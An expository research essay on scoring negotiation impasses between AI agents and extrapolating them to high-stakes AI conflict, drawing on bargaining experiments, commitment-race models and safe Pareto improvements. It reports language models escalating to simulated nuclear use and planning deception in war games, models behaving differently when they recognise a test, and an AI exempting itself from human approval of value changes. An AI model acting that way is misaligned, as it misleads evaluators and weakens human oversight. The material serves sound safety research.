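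A refusal can also benefit the refuser later by protecting a reputation for firmness. Suppose a seller turns down a deal that would have given each side 20, and ten later buyers each pay 3 more as a result. The seller loses 20 and gains 30, so refusing was profitable. But the 30 comes from the later buyers, and the missed deal cost the two sides 40 in total, so the impasse was still inefficient. It might not be inefficient if the reputation benefits others too, for example if refusing to deal with a supplier that broke a contract leads other suppliers to keep theirs.

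Some deals benefit both negotiators but harm other people. If two suppliers' agents agree to fix prices, each supplier might gain 10 while customers lose 50. Lee's scoring, the supply-chain benchmark and TERMS-Bench all count only the two negotiators' payoffs, so a refusal to fix prices would count as a failure. The simplest remedy is to exclude such deals before looking for a zone of possible agreement. Refusing them then counts as a warranted no-deal, unless the agent also missed a legitimate deal.

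When agents negotiate in ordinary language, it can be unclear whether they reached a deal. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, found that their software had missed some agreements in free-form talks. After they corrected for this, about 97 percent of the talks had succeeded, and the apparent advantage of a more structured procedure shrank considerably.

### A scoring rule

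An evaluator could combine these points as follows:

1. Before the talks, record both sides' limits and exclude deals that are illegal or do serious harm to others.
2. Check whether any remaining deal would leave both sides better off than walking away, by more than the chosen margin.
3. Assign each encounter to one of the four cells. Count a deal outside either side's limit as loss-making, and note separately when talks ran out of time.
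4. Report the inefficient impasse rate as a share of encounters in which a worthwhile deal existed, and the loss-making deal rate as a share of all encounters.
5. Calculate the value lost in each encounter.

The last step uses

lost value = best possible joint gain − joint gain achieved,

where the best possible gain is zero if no worthwhile deal existed. A warranted no-deal loses nothing, and a sale between a seller who needs 80 and a buyer who can pay 70 loses 10. The loss-making deal rate is still necessary, because a sale at 95 when the zone runs from 60 to 90 achieves the full joint gain but leaves the buyer worse off.

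If every worthwhile deal in the earlier example has a joint gain of 20 and every loss-making deal loses 10, agent A's encounters lose an average of 0.6 and agent B's lose 6.3. When limits are private, the evaluator should also subtract the loss that would remain under even the best procedure. In the example with limits from 0 to 100, that unavoidable loss averages 2.6 per encounter, so a pair whose loss averages 4 could have avoided only 1.4.

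## From laboratory impasse rates to high-stakes conflict

In the experiments so far, an agent that failed to reach a deal lost some tokens or a little money. Researchers who study AI conflict worry about much more serious failures, such as a breakdown in talks between two national AI projects. Disagreement rates in small division games might be evidence about those failures. The weaker claim is that whatever raises the disagreement rate in a game would also raise it in a serious dispute. The stronger claim is that the rates themselves carry over, so a pair of models that fails to agree in 10 percent of games would fail in roughly 10 percent of disputes.

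### A model of bargaining between powerful AIs

DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026) describes this kind of dispute. Two AIs, Alice and Bob, want the same resource, which could be computing power or a say in the values of an AI that they will train together. The model comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing catastrophic failures of cooperation between powerful AIs.

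The model has two phases, before and after a time *T*. Before *T*, each AI can credibly bind itself to limits on how it will bargain, such as never accepting less than 50 percent. It can also open or close the channels through which it learns about the other's commitments, or spend the time preparing. Each AI eventually commits to a single program, a procedure for deciding what to demand and what to do if the talks fail. *T* is the first moment when each AI knows the other's program.

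After *T*, the programs bargain and may either agree on compatible demands or lock in incompatible ones, such as 50 percent for Alice and 70 percent for Bob. If the demands are incompatible, each AI takes its outside option, which can be anything from leaving the resource alone to starting a conflict. A program can also base its demands on how the other program would behave. For example, Alice's might demand everything if it can prove that Bob's would eventually give in, and otherwise accept no less than half.

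The Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda gives an example of how commitments made before *T* can go wrong. Two AIs can each bind a successor to demand 60 percent, but each needs time to verify what the other has done. If both commit during this delay, the demands total 120 percent and neither AI can withdraw its own. Schelling's crossing letters have the same structure.

A simplified calculation shows how much the verification delay matters. Suppose each AI binds its successor at a random moment in a seven-day period, verification takes one day, and an AI that sees the other's commitment before making its own settles for 40 percent. The AIs clash if they act less than a day apart, which happens in 1 − (6/7)² = 27 percent of cases. If both hurry to be first and the period shrinks to two days, they clash in 75 percent of cases. The demands are the same in both scenarios, so a test that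 measured only demands would not detect the difference in risk.

The Center on Long-Term Risk doubts that the problem would be solved by commitments that lapse when they meet an incompatible one, because an AI that will back down after a clash gives the other a reason to demand more. Each AI may therefore prefer a commitment it cannot revoke.

### What a division game leaves out

An AI that has bound its successor has a rigidity of 1, so every clash becomes a disagreement. In the earlier example, where 40 percent of encounters produced clashes, the disagreement rate would rise from about 20 percent to 40 percent if both sides bound themselves completely and made the same demands. Experiments that give agents several rounds to revise their demands may therefore underestimate how often AIs with stronger commitments would fail to agree.

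Mutual inspection could have the opposite effect, because two programs that can read each other may find a deal that two agents guessing at each other's demands would miss. But DiGiovanni does not assume that AIs will always want to inspect each other. Suppose Alice plans to use a sophisticated program but can't yet commit to it credibly. Bob might commit to a high demand first, hoping that Alice will see it and adapt. Alice could avoid looking at Bob's commitments until her own is ready, so that he gains nothing by moving early. Bob might do the same, and the two could then commit to incompatible demands without knowing it.

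Human approval is another possible safeguard that most of these games lack. If an agent had to consult a person before making a binding commitment or walking away, that person could weigh the demand against the consequences of failing to agree. But Babcock and colleagues' mock lawsuits showed that people are biased in judging their own side's demands, so two overseers could each approve the demand their own agent already favoured.

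A badly written approval rule could even block a way to limit a conflict. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, developers forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. A war then kills everyone who could give approval, so the AI cannot adopt a change that would make the fighting less destructive. The Center suggests an exception for a narrow kind of change when consulting humans is impossible, and expects it to add little risk of misalignment. But the AI would have to judge whether consultation was impossible, and an error could be serious.

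The model also leaves out some of the causes that laboratory experiments study. DiGiovanni assumes that all commitments are fully credible and that neither AI has private information, whereas Roth and Murnighan's disagreement rates depended on what each player knew about the other. The model includes only two AIs, so reputation plays no explicit part, and it does not represent the developers' strategic choices. DiGiovanni also does not assume that the AIs will reach an equilibrium or have accurate beliefs about each other before *T*, so the earlier formulas in which agents randomize at exactly the right rate may not describe them.

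### When failed talks start a fight

Experiments with people can at least show what happens when failing to agree is expensive. In Herbst, Konrad and Morath's (2015) *Balance of power and the propensity of conflict*, students in Munich bargained over a prize of 549 points in a Nash demand game. If their demands were incompatible, they fought for the whole prize by buying effort. A player who bought 60 percent of the total effort had a 60 percent chance of winning, and neither player got the cost of the effort back. Effort was cheaper for one player than for the other, which made that player stronger. In other groups, the experimenters proposed a split that reflected the players' strengths and gave both more than they could expect from fighting, and the players could only accept or reject it.

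| Rate of conflict | Nearly equal strength | Very unequal strength |
|---|---|---|
| **Players choose their own demands** | 26.9% | 53.2% |
| **Players respond to a proposed split** | 33.6% | 35.9% |

Inequality doubled the conflict rate only when players had to choose their own demands. In the unequal version, the stronger player could expect about 332 points from a fight if both fought optimally, more than an equal split would give them. The pair therefore had to find another division without talking, as Anbarci and Feltovich's subjects had to when one of them had a very good alternative. Players didn't have to guess when a split was proposed, but about a third of those encounters still ended in a fight, more often because the weaker player refused. Herbst and colleagues suggest that some weaker players gave up money for a small chance of finishing ahead.

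Fights were more frequent in the unequal version, but each used up less effort. When players chose their own demands, an average fight used up effort worth about 306 points if the players were nearly equal and 228 if they were not. Multiplying by the conflict rates gives an average loss per encounter of about 82 points for nearly equal players and 121 for unequal ones.

Unequal power does not always have this effect. Herbst and colleagues describe a 2013 experiment by Sieberg and others in which players took turns making offers and a lottery decided the outcome if they failed to agree. Early agreement was not clearly related to how unequal the players' chances in the lottery were.

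Miettinen, Ropponen and Sääskilahti (2019), in *Prospect Theory, Fairness, and the Escalation of Conflict at Negotiation Impasse*, separated the failure to agree from the decision to escalate. In their experiment, 316 students in Jena bargained in pairs over 200 units. Each player stated an offer and the least they would accept, and a random draw decided whose offer counted. If they failed to agree, one player got 10 and the other got 200, unless the disadvantaged player chose to escalate. Escalating cost both players money and gave the disadvantaged player a chance of winning 80 of the 200 units. For half of the participants, escalation instead gave each player their expected payoff for certain.

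| Cost of escalating to each player, and chance of winning | No deal | Disadvantaged player chose to escalate | Joint loss from an escalated dispute | Average joint loss per encounter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10 units, 70%** | 53% | 86% | 10 | 4 |
| **58 units, 70%** | 37% | 60% | 106 | 22 |
| **10 units, 10%** | 49% | 56% | 10 | 1 |

The last two columns are calculated from the payoffs and compare each outcome with a deal, which gave the players 200 units in total. The average loss assumes that escalation choices were unrelated to whether the pair reached a deal. It also accounts for the slightly higher total of 210 units when talks failed and nobody escalated.

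Making escalation more destructive reduced the disagreement rate from 53 to 37 percent, but the average loss rose more than fivefold because each escalated dispute destroyed much more. Higher stakes can therefore increase average losses even when they make people more cautious. Two levels of potential loss, both small in absolute terms, are not enough to predict how often bargainers would fail to agree if the loss were catastrophic.

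Some of these refusals would have been justified if everyone had been selfish. In the last two rows, escalating gave the disadvantaged player 8 units on average, compared with 10 for doing nothing. An advantaged player who expected a selfish partner could count on 200 units without a deal, so had no reason to share. But most disadvantaged players escalated anyway. In the expensive condition, this lowered their own payoff by 2 units on average and the other player's by 114.

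Miettinen and colleagues attribute this to people's dislike of being behind, which makes them willing to gamble on catching up. Players escalated more often when the outcome of escalating was uncertain (73 percent) than when they received the average outcome for sure (56 percent). An AI that cared only about its own share would lack this motive, but one that learned from human behaviour might have something like it.

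### Language models in a simulated nuclear crisis

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) provides some evidence on how language models behave when failure is supposed to be catastrophic. In its 21 simulated crises, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all now well behind the best models, led rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six of these games, and each model played one against a copy of itself. On every turn, both leaders announced an intention and privately chose an action, which did not have to match it.

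No model ever chose any of the eight available ways of giving ground, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender. The most accommodating action any model took was returning to the starting position, which made up 6.9 percent of choices. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. These percentages are imprecise because each model played a side only 14 times, counting both sides of its game against itself.

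Escalation was greater in games with deadlines. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne cautions that only certain scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. Both times GPT-5.2 reached full strategic nuclear war, a simulated accident had replaced its chosen action with a more extreme one.

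Payne also found that conflict sped up when both sides were highly credible. Better commitment technology might therefore fail to deter a clash, as in the models where each side makes a large demand because its commitments are likely to hold. But the leaders in these games could break their word. Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they announced about three-quarters of the time and Gemini about half the time, so their announcements were much weaker than the commitments in DiGiovanni's model.

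These results do not show that the models have a rigidity of 1 in bargaining, because a model that will not surrender in a war game might still lower its price in a negotiation. Every game ended with a winner, so the results also do not measure how often the models missed a settlement that both sides preferred. One of the two leaders had a risk-tolerant profile, which may have encouraged escalation.

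### Tests that a model may recognize

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* argues more broadly against drawing conclusions from simulated games. Results from simple games may not generalize to complicated settings, while complicated games make it hard to tell whether an agent failed because it was uncooperative or because it reasoned badly. Small changes in wording can alter a language model's choices even when the payoffs stay the same. Classic games also probably appear in the training data, so a model may recall the usual answer to a prisoner's dilemma without being inclined to cooperate elsewhere.

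An incompetent agent can look cooperative too. If a model does not understand how to exploit its partner, its restraint is weak evidence of what a more capable model would do. This problem has probably shrunk as models have improved, and the models in Payne's simulation made detailed plans to deceive each other.

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is harder to deal with. The Cooperative AI Foundation cites several studies in which language models changed their behaviour when they recognized a test, and a simulated crisis may be especially easy to recognize because it is unlike anything in normal use. Suppose a model demands 50 out of 100 when it suspects a test and 60 when it does not, and it suspects a test in 90 percent of test encounters. Two copies that form their suspicions independently would reach a deal only if both suspected a test, so they would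 clash in 19 percent of tests. If they never suspected a test after deployment, they would clash every time. Tests could also overstate the risk if a model escalates in what it takes to be a game but would be careful in a real dispute.

The Foundation proposes measuring the capabilities and propensities that affect whether agents cooperate. A capability is something an agent can do, such as deceive a partner, and a propensity is how inclined it is to do so. Researchers would have to find out how each property affects the outcome of an interaction and, separately, how strongly a given agent has it. The Foundation's list includes whether an agent keeps its commitments even when that leaves it worse off, what it assumes about unfamiliar partners, whether it looks for outcomes that benefit both sides, and whether it minds others doing better than it does.

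Solo demand distributions and rigidity are already components of this kind. Researchers can measure a single property in many tasks, some of which look like ordinary work, so a model is less likely to recognize them as tests. In the successor example, they could measure how often an AI binds itself before checking what the other side has done, and how that changes when checking takes longer.

Component measurements have their own weaknesses. An agent may show a property with some partners but not others, and the list may omit an important property. The Cooperative AI Foundation also expects the propensities of current models to be weak evidence about future agents trained for other purposes, because developers currently train models to be helpful and harmless. It therefore sees simulations as a way to check whether agents with known properties interact as predicted.

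Real transactions largely avoid the problem of artificial settings. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents bought and sold goods for employees in the company's San Francisco office for a week. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal*, they completed 186 transactions worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. This shows that agents can make real deals without human help at any step, but it does not give a disagreement rate, because an unsold item may have attracted no buyer at all or none willing to pay the seller's minimum price. The stakes were also low, at about $22 per sale on average, and both sides used models from the same developer.

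### Making a clash less costly

If AIs may sometimes make incompatible demands whatever their developers do, limiting the damage is worth trying. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever strategies they started with. Agents that adopt one can keep their original demands and still lose less when those demands clash. They do not have to agree on a fair division, whereas norm-adaptive agents avoid a clash by finding a norm that both accept.

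The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two main ways to do this. One is renegotiation after a clash, as in the earlier example of two assistants scheduling a meeting. In the Center's example, one AI demands 50 percent of the influence over a successor's values and another demands 80 percent. Under their original programs, one of them then triggers a doomsday device. With renegotiation, they still fight for control, but without the device.

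The other way is a surrogate goal. An AI that expects threats could come to care about something otherwise worthless, such as a digital token, and concede as much to protect the token as it would to protect a power station. Someone who would have threatened the power station can then threaten the token and expect the same concession. If the AI refuses and the other side carries out the threat, only the token is lost.

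Making failure less harmful can backfire if it changes what agents demand. In the earlier model of attempted commitment, with a claim of 70 and attempts that succeed 80 percent of the time, agents failed to agree in 16 percent of encounters and averaged 42 each. Suppose they arrange for each to get 20 instead of nothing when both are committed. If they keep committing as often as before, their average rises to 45.2. But because a clash is now less harmful, each has a reason to attempt commitment more often. In the new equilibrium they fail to agree in 44 percent of encounters and average only 36.7, so both are worse off than without the arrangement.

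The Center on Long-Term Risk recognizes this danger and expects agents to join such an arrangement only if joining does not encourage the other side to demand more. How agents would check this is an open question. They might also disagree about which improvement to adopt, or make commitments that rule out every improvement.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, improve every outcome in proportion so that the incentives stay the same. Their example is a version of Chicken, where each player can dare or swerve and both suffer if both dare. The second player can also concede completely, which a rational player would never do. The players agree to write their moves on paper first and let the result determine what they actually do.

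| Moves on paper | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| **Both dare** | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| **First dares, second swerves** | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| **First swerves, second dares** | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| **Both swerve** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. If the first player dares and the second swerves on paper, the second concedes completely in the real game, which gives payoffs of 8 and 0. The first then pays the second 3 in compensation. If both dare on paper, a random draw makes both dare in the real game with probability 5/12 and both swerve otherwise.

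The agreement doesn't make daring more tempting, because it halves both what a player can gain by daring and what a player can lose. In the equilibrium where both players randomize, each dares one time in six with or without the agreement. Both dare in 1 of 36 encounters either way, but the agreement reduces real collisions to about 1 in 86. A test that counted only incompatible choices would show no improvement.

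To see how often such agreements exist, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 350,000 random two-player games with three to nine actions per player. The table shows how often a safe Pareto improvement was available, depending on what the players could commit to.

| What players can commit to | An improvement exists | Both players can gain |
|---|---|---|
| **Acting on the result of a game on paper** | 9% | 8% |
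| **The same, and destroying some of their own payoff** | 11% | 8% |
| **The same game on paper, with payments to each other** | 46% | 13% |
| **Giving delegates different goals** | 6% | 6% |

Payments made improvements much more common, but in a third of all games only one player could gain. The other would lose nothing by agreeing but would have no reason to agree either. When both could gain, payments tended to make it harder to choose among the improvements, because the players could divide the gains in more ways. These percentages compare the methods with each other. They do not estimate how many conflicts between AIs would allow an improvement, because the payoffs were random and not sampled from real disputes.

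Their theorems also imply that the first three methods fail in a demand game where each player asks for 60 or 40 out of 100. The 60–40 and 40–60 outcomes both use up the whole 100, so in either case one player can gain only if the other loses. If the agreement must leave both outcomes unchanged and change all the others in proportion, it can't change anything.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld's remedy works even here if the players can find an outside investor. The players choose their moves on paper but agree always to collect the full 100, pay themselves only what those moves would have earned, and give the rest to the investor. In the equilibrium described at the beginning, players who randomize between 60 and 40 together lose an average of 20 through clashes and unclaimed shares. An investor who expected this could pay them up to 20 in advance for the right to the remainder. The scheme works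 only if selling this right does not affect how they play, so the investor must have no influence over them, and they must not commit to moves that would raise the price of the right.

Demand games that give players zero when their demands are incompatible may understate the value of safe Pareto improvements. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, the improvement that DiGiovanni and colleagues proposed leaves no agent worse off than if it had fully conceded. This guarantee adds nothing in these games, because an agent that concedes everything also gets zero, but it matters in a war that would leave both sides worse off than surrender.

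### How far the rates can carry

The case for extrapolation is that some causes of impasse do not depend on the size of the prize. Two agents can make incompatible demands whenever each must choose before it knows the other's demand, and higher stakes do not remove this uncertainty. Unequal positions made agreement harder both when Anbarci and Feltovich's subjects stood to lose a few pounds and when Herbst and colleagues' subjects had to pay for a fight. Incompatible norms also caused failures in both people and simple learning agents, despite how different they are. These results support the modest claim that some of the same causes would operate in a serious dispute.

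The bolder reading has much weaker support. Clash rates between language models varied with the partner, the prompt and whether the models could talk, all of which would differ in a high-stakes dispute. Future AIs may also have commitments that no current experiment includes, and could use them either to bind themselves sooner or to limit the damage. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans its own tests of current models but considers it unclear how well the evidence will apply to future ones.

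Even a perfectly realistic test would need to be very large to rule out a rare disaster. If 300 independent encounters produce no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 encounters without a failure. A company buying office supplies might accept a 1 percent failure rate, but two states whose failed talks could start a war would need a much lower one.

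Researchers could test extrapolation on a smaller scale. They could use ordinary tasks to measure each model's demands, rigidity and tendency to commit early, then publish a predicted disagreement rate for a pair of models in a new setting with larger stakes and slower verification. Next, they could run the encounters and compare the results with the prediction. If such predictions held as the stakes and delays increased, there would be more reason to trust them somewhat beyond the range tested. If predictions based on $20 sales failed for $20,000 contracts, nobody should rely on them for a conflict between states.
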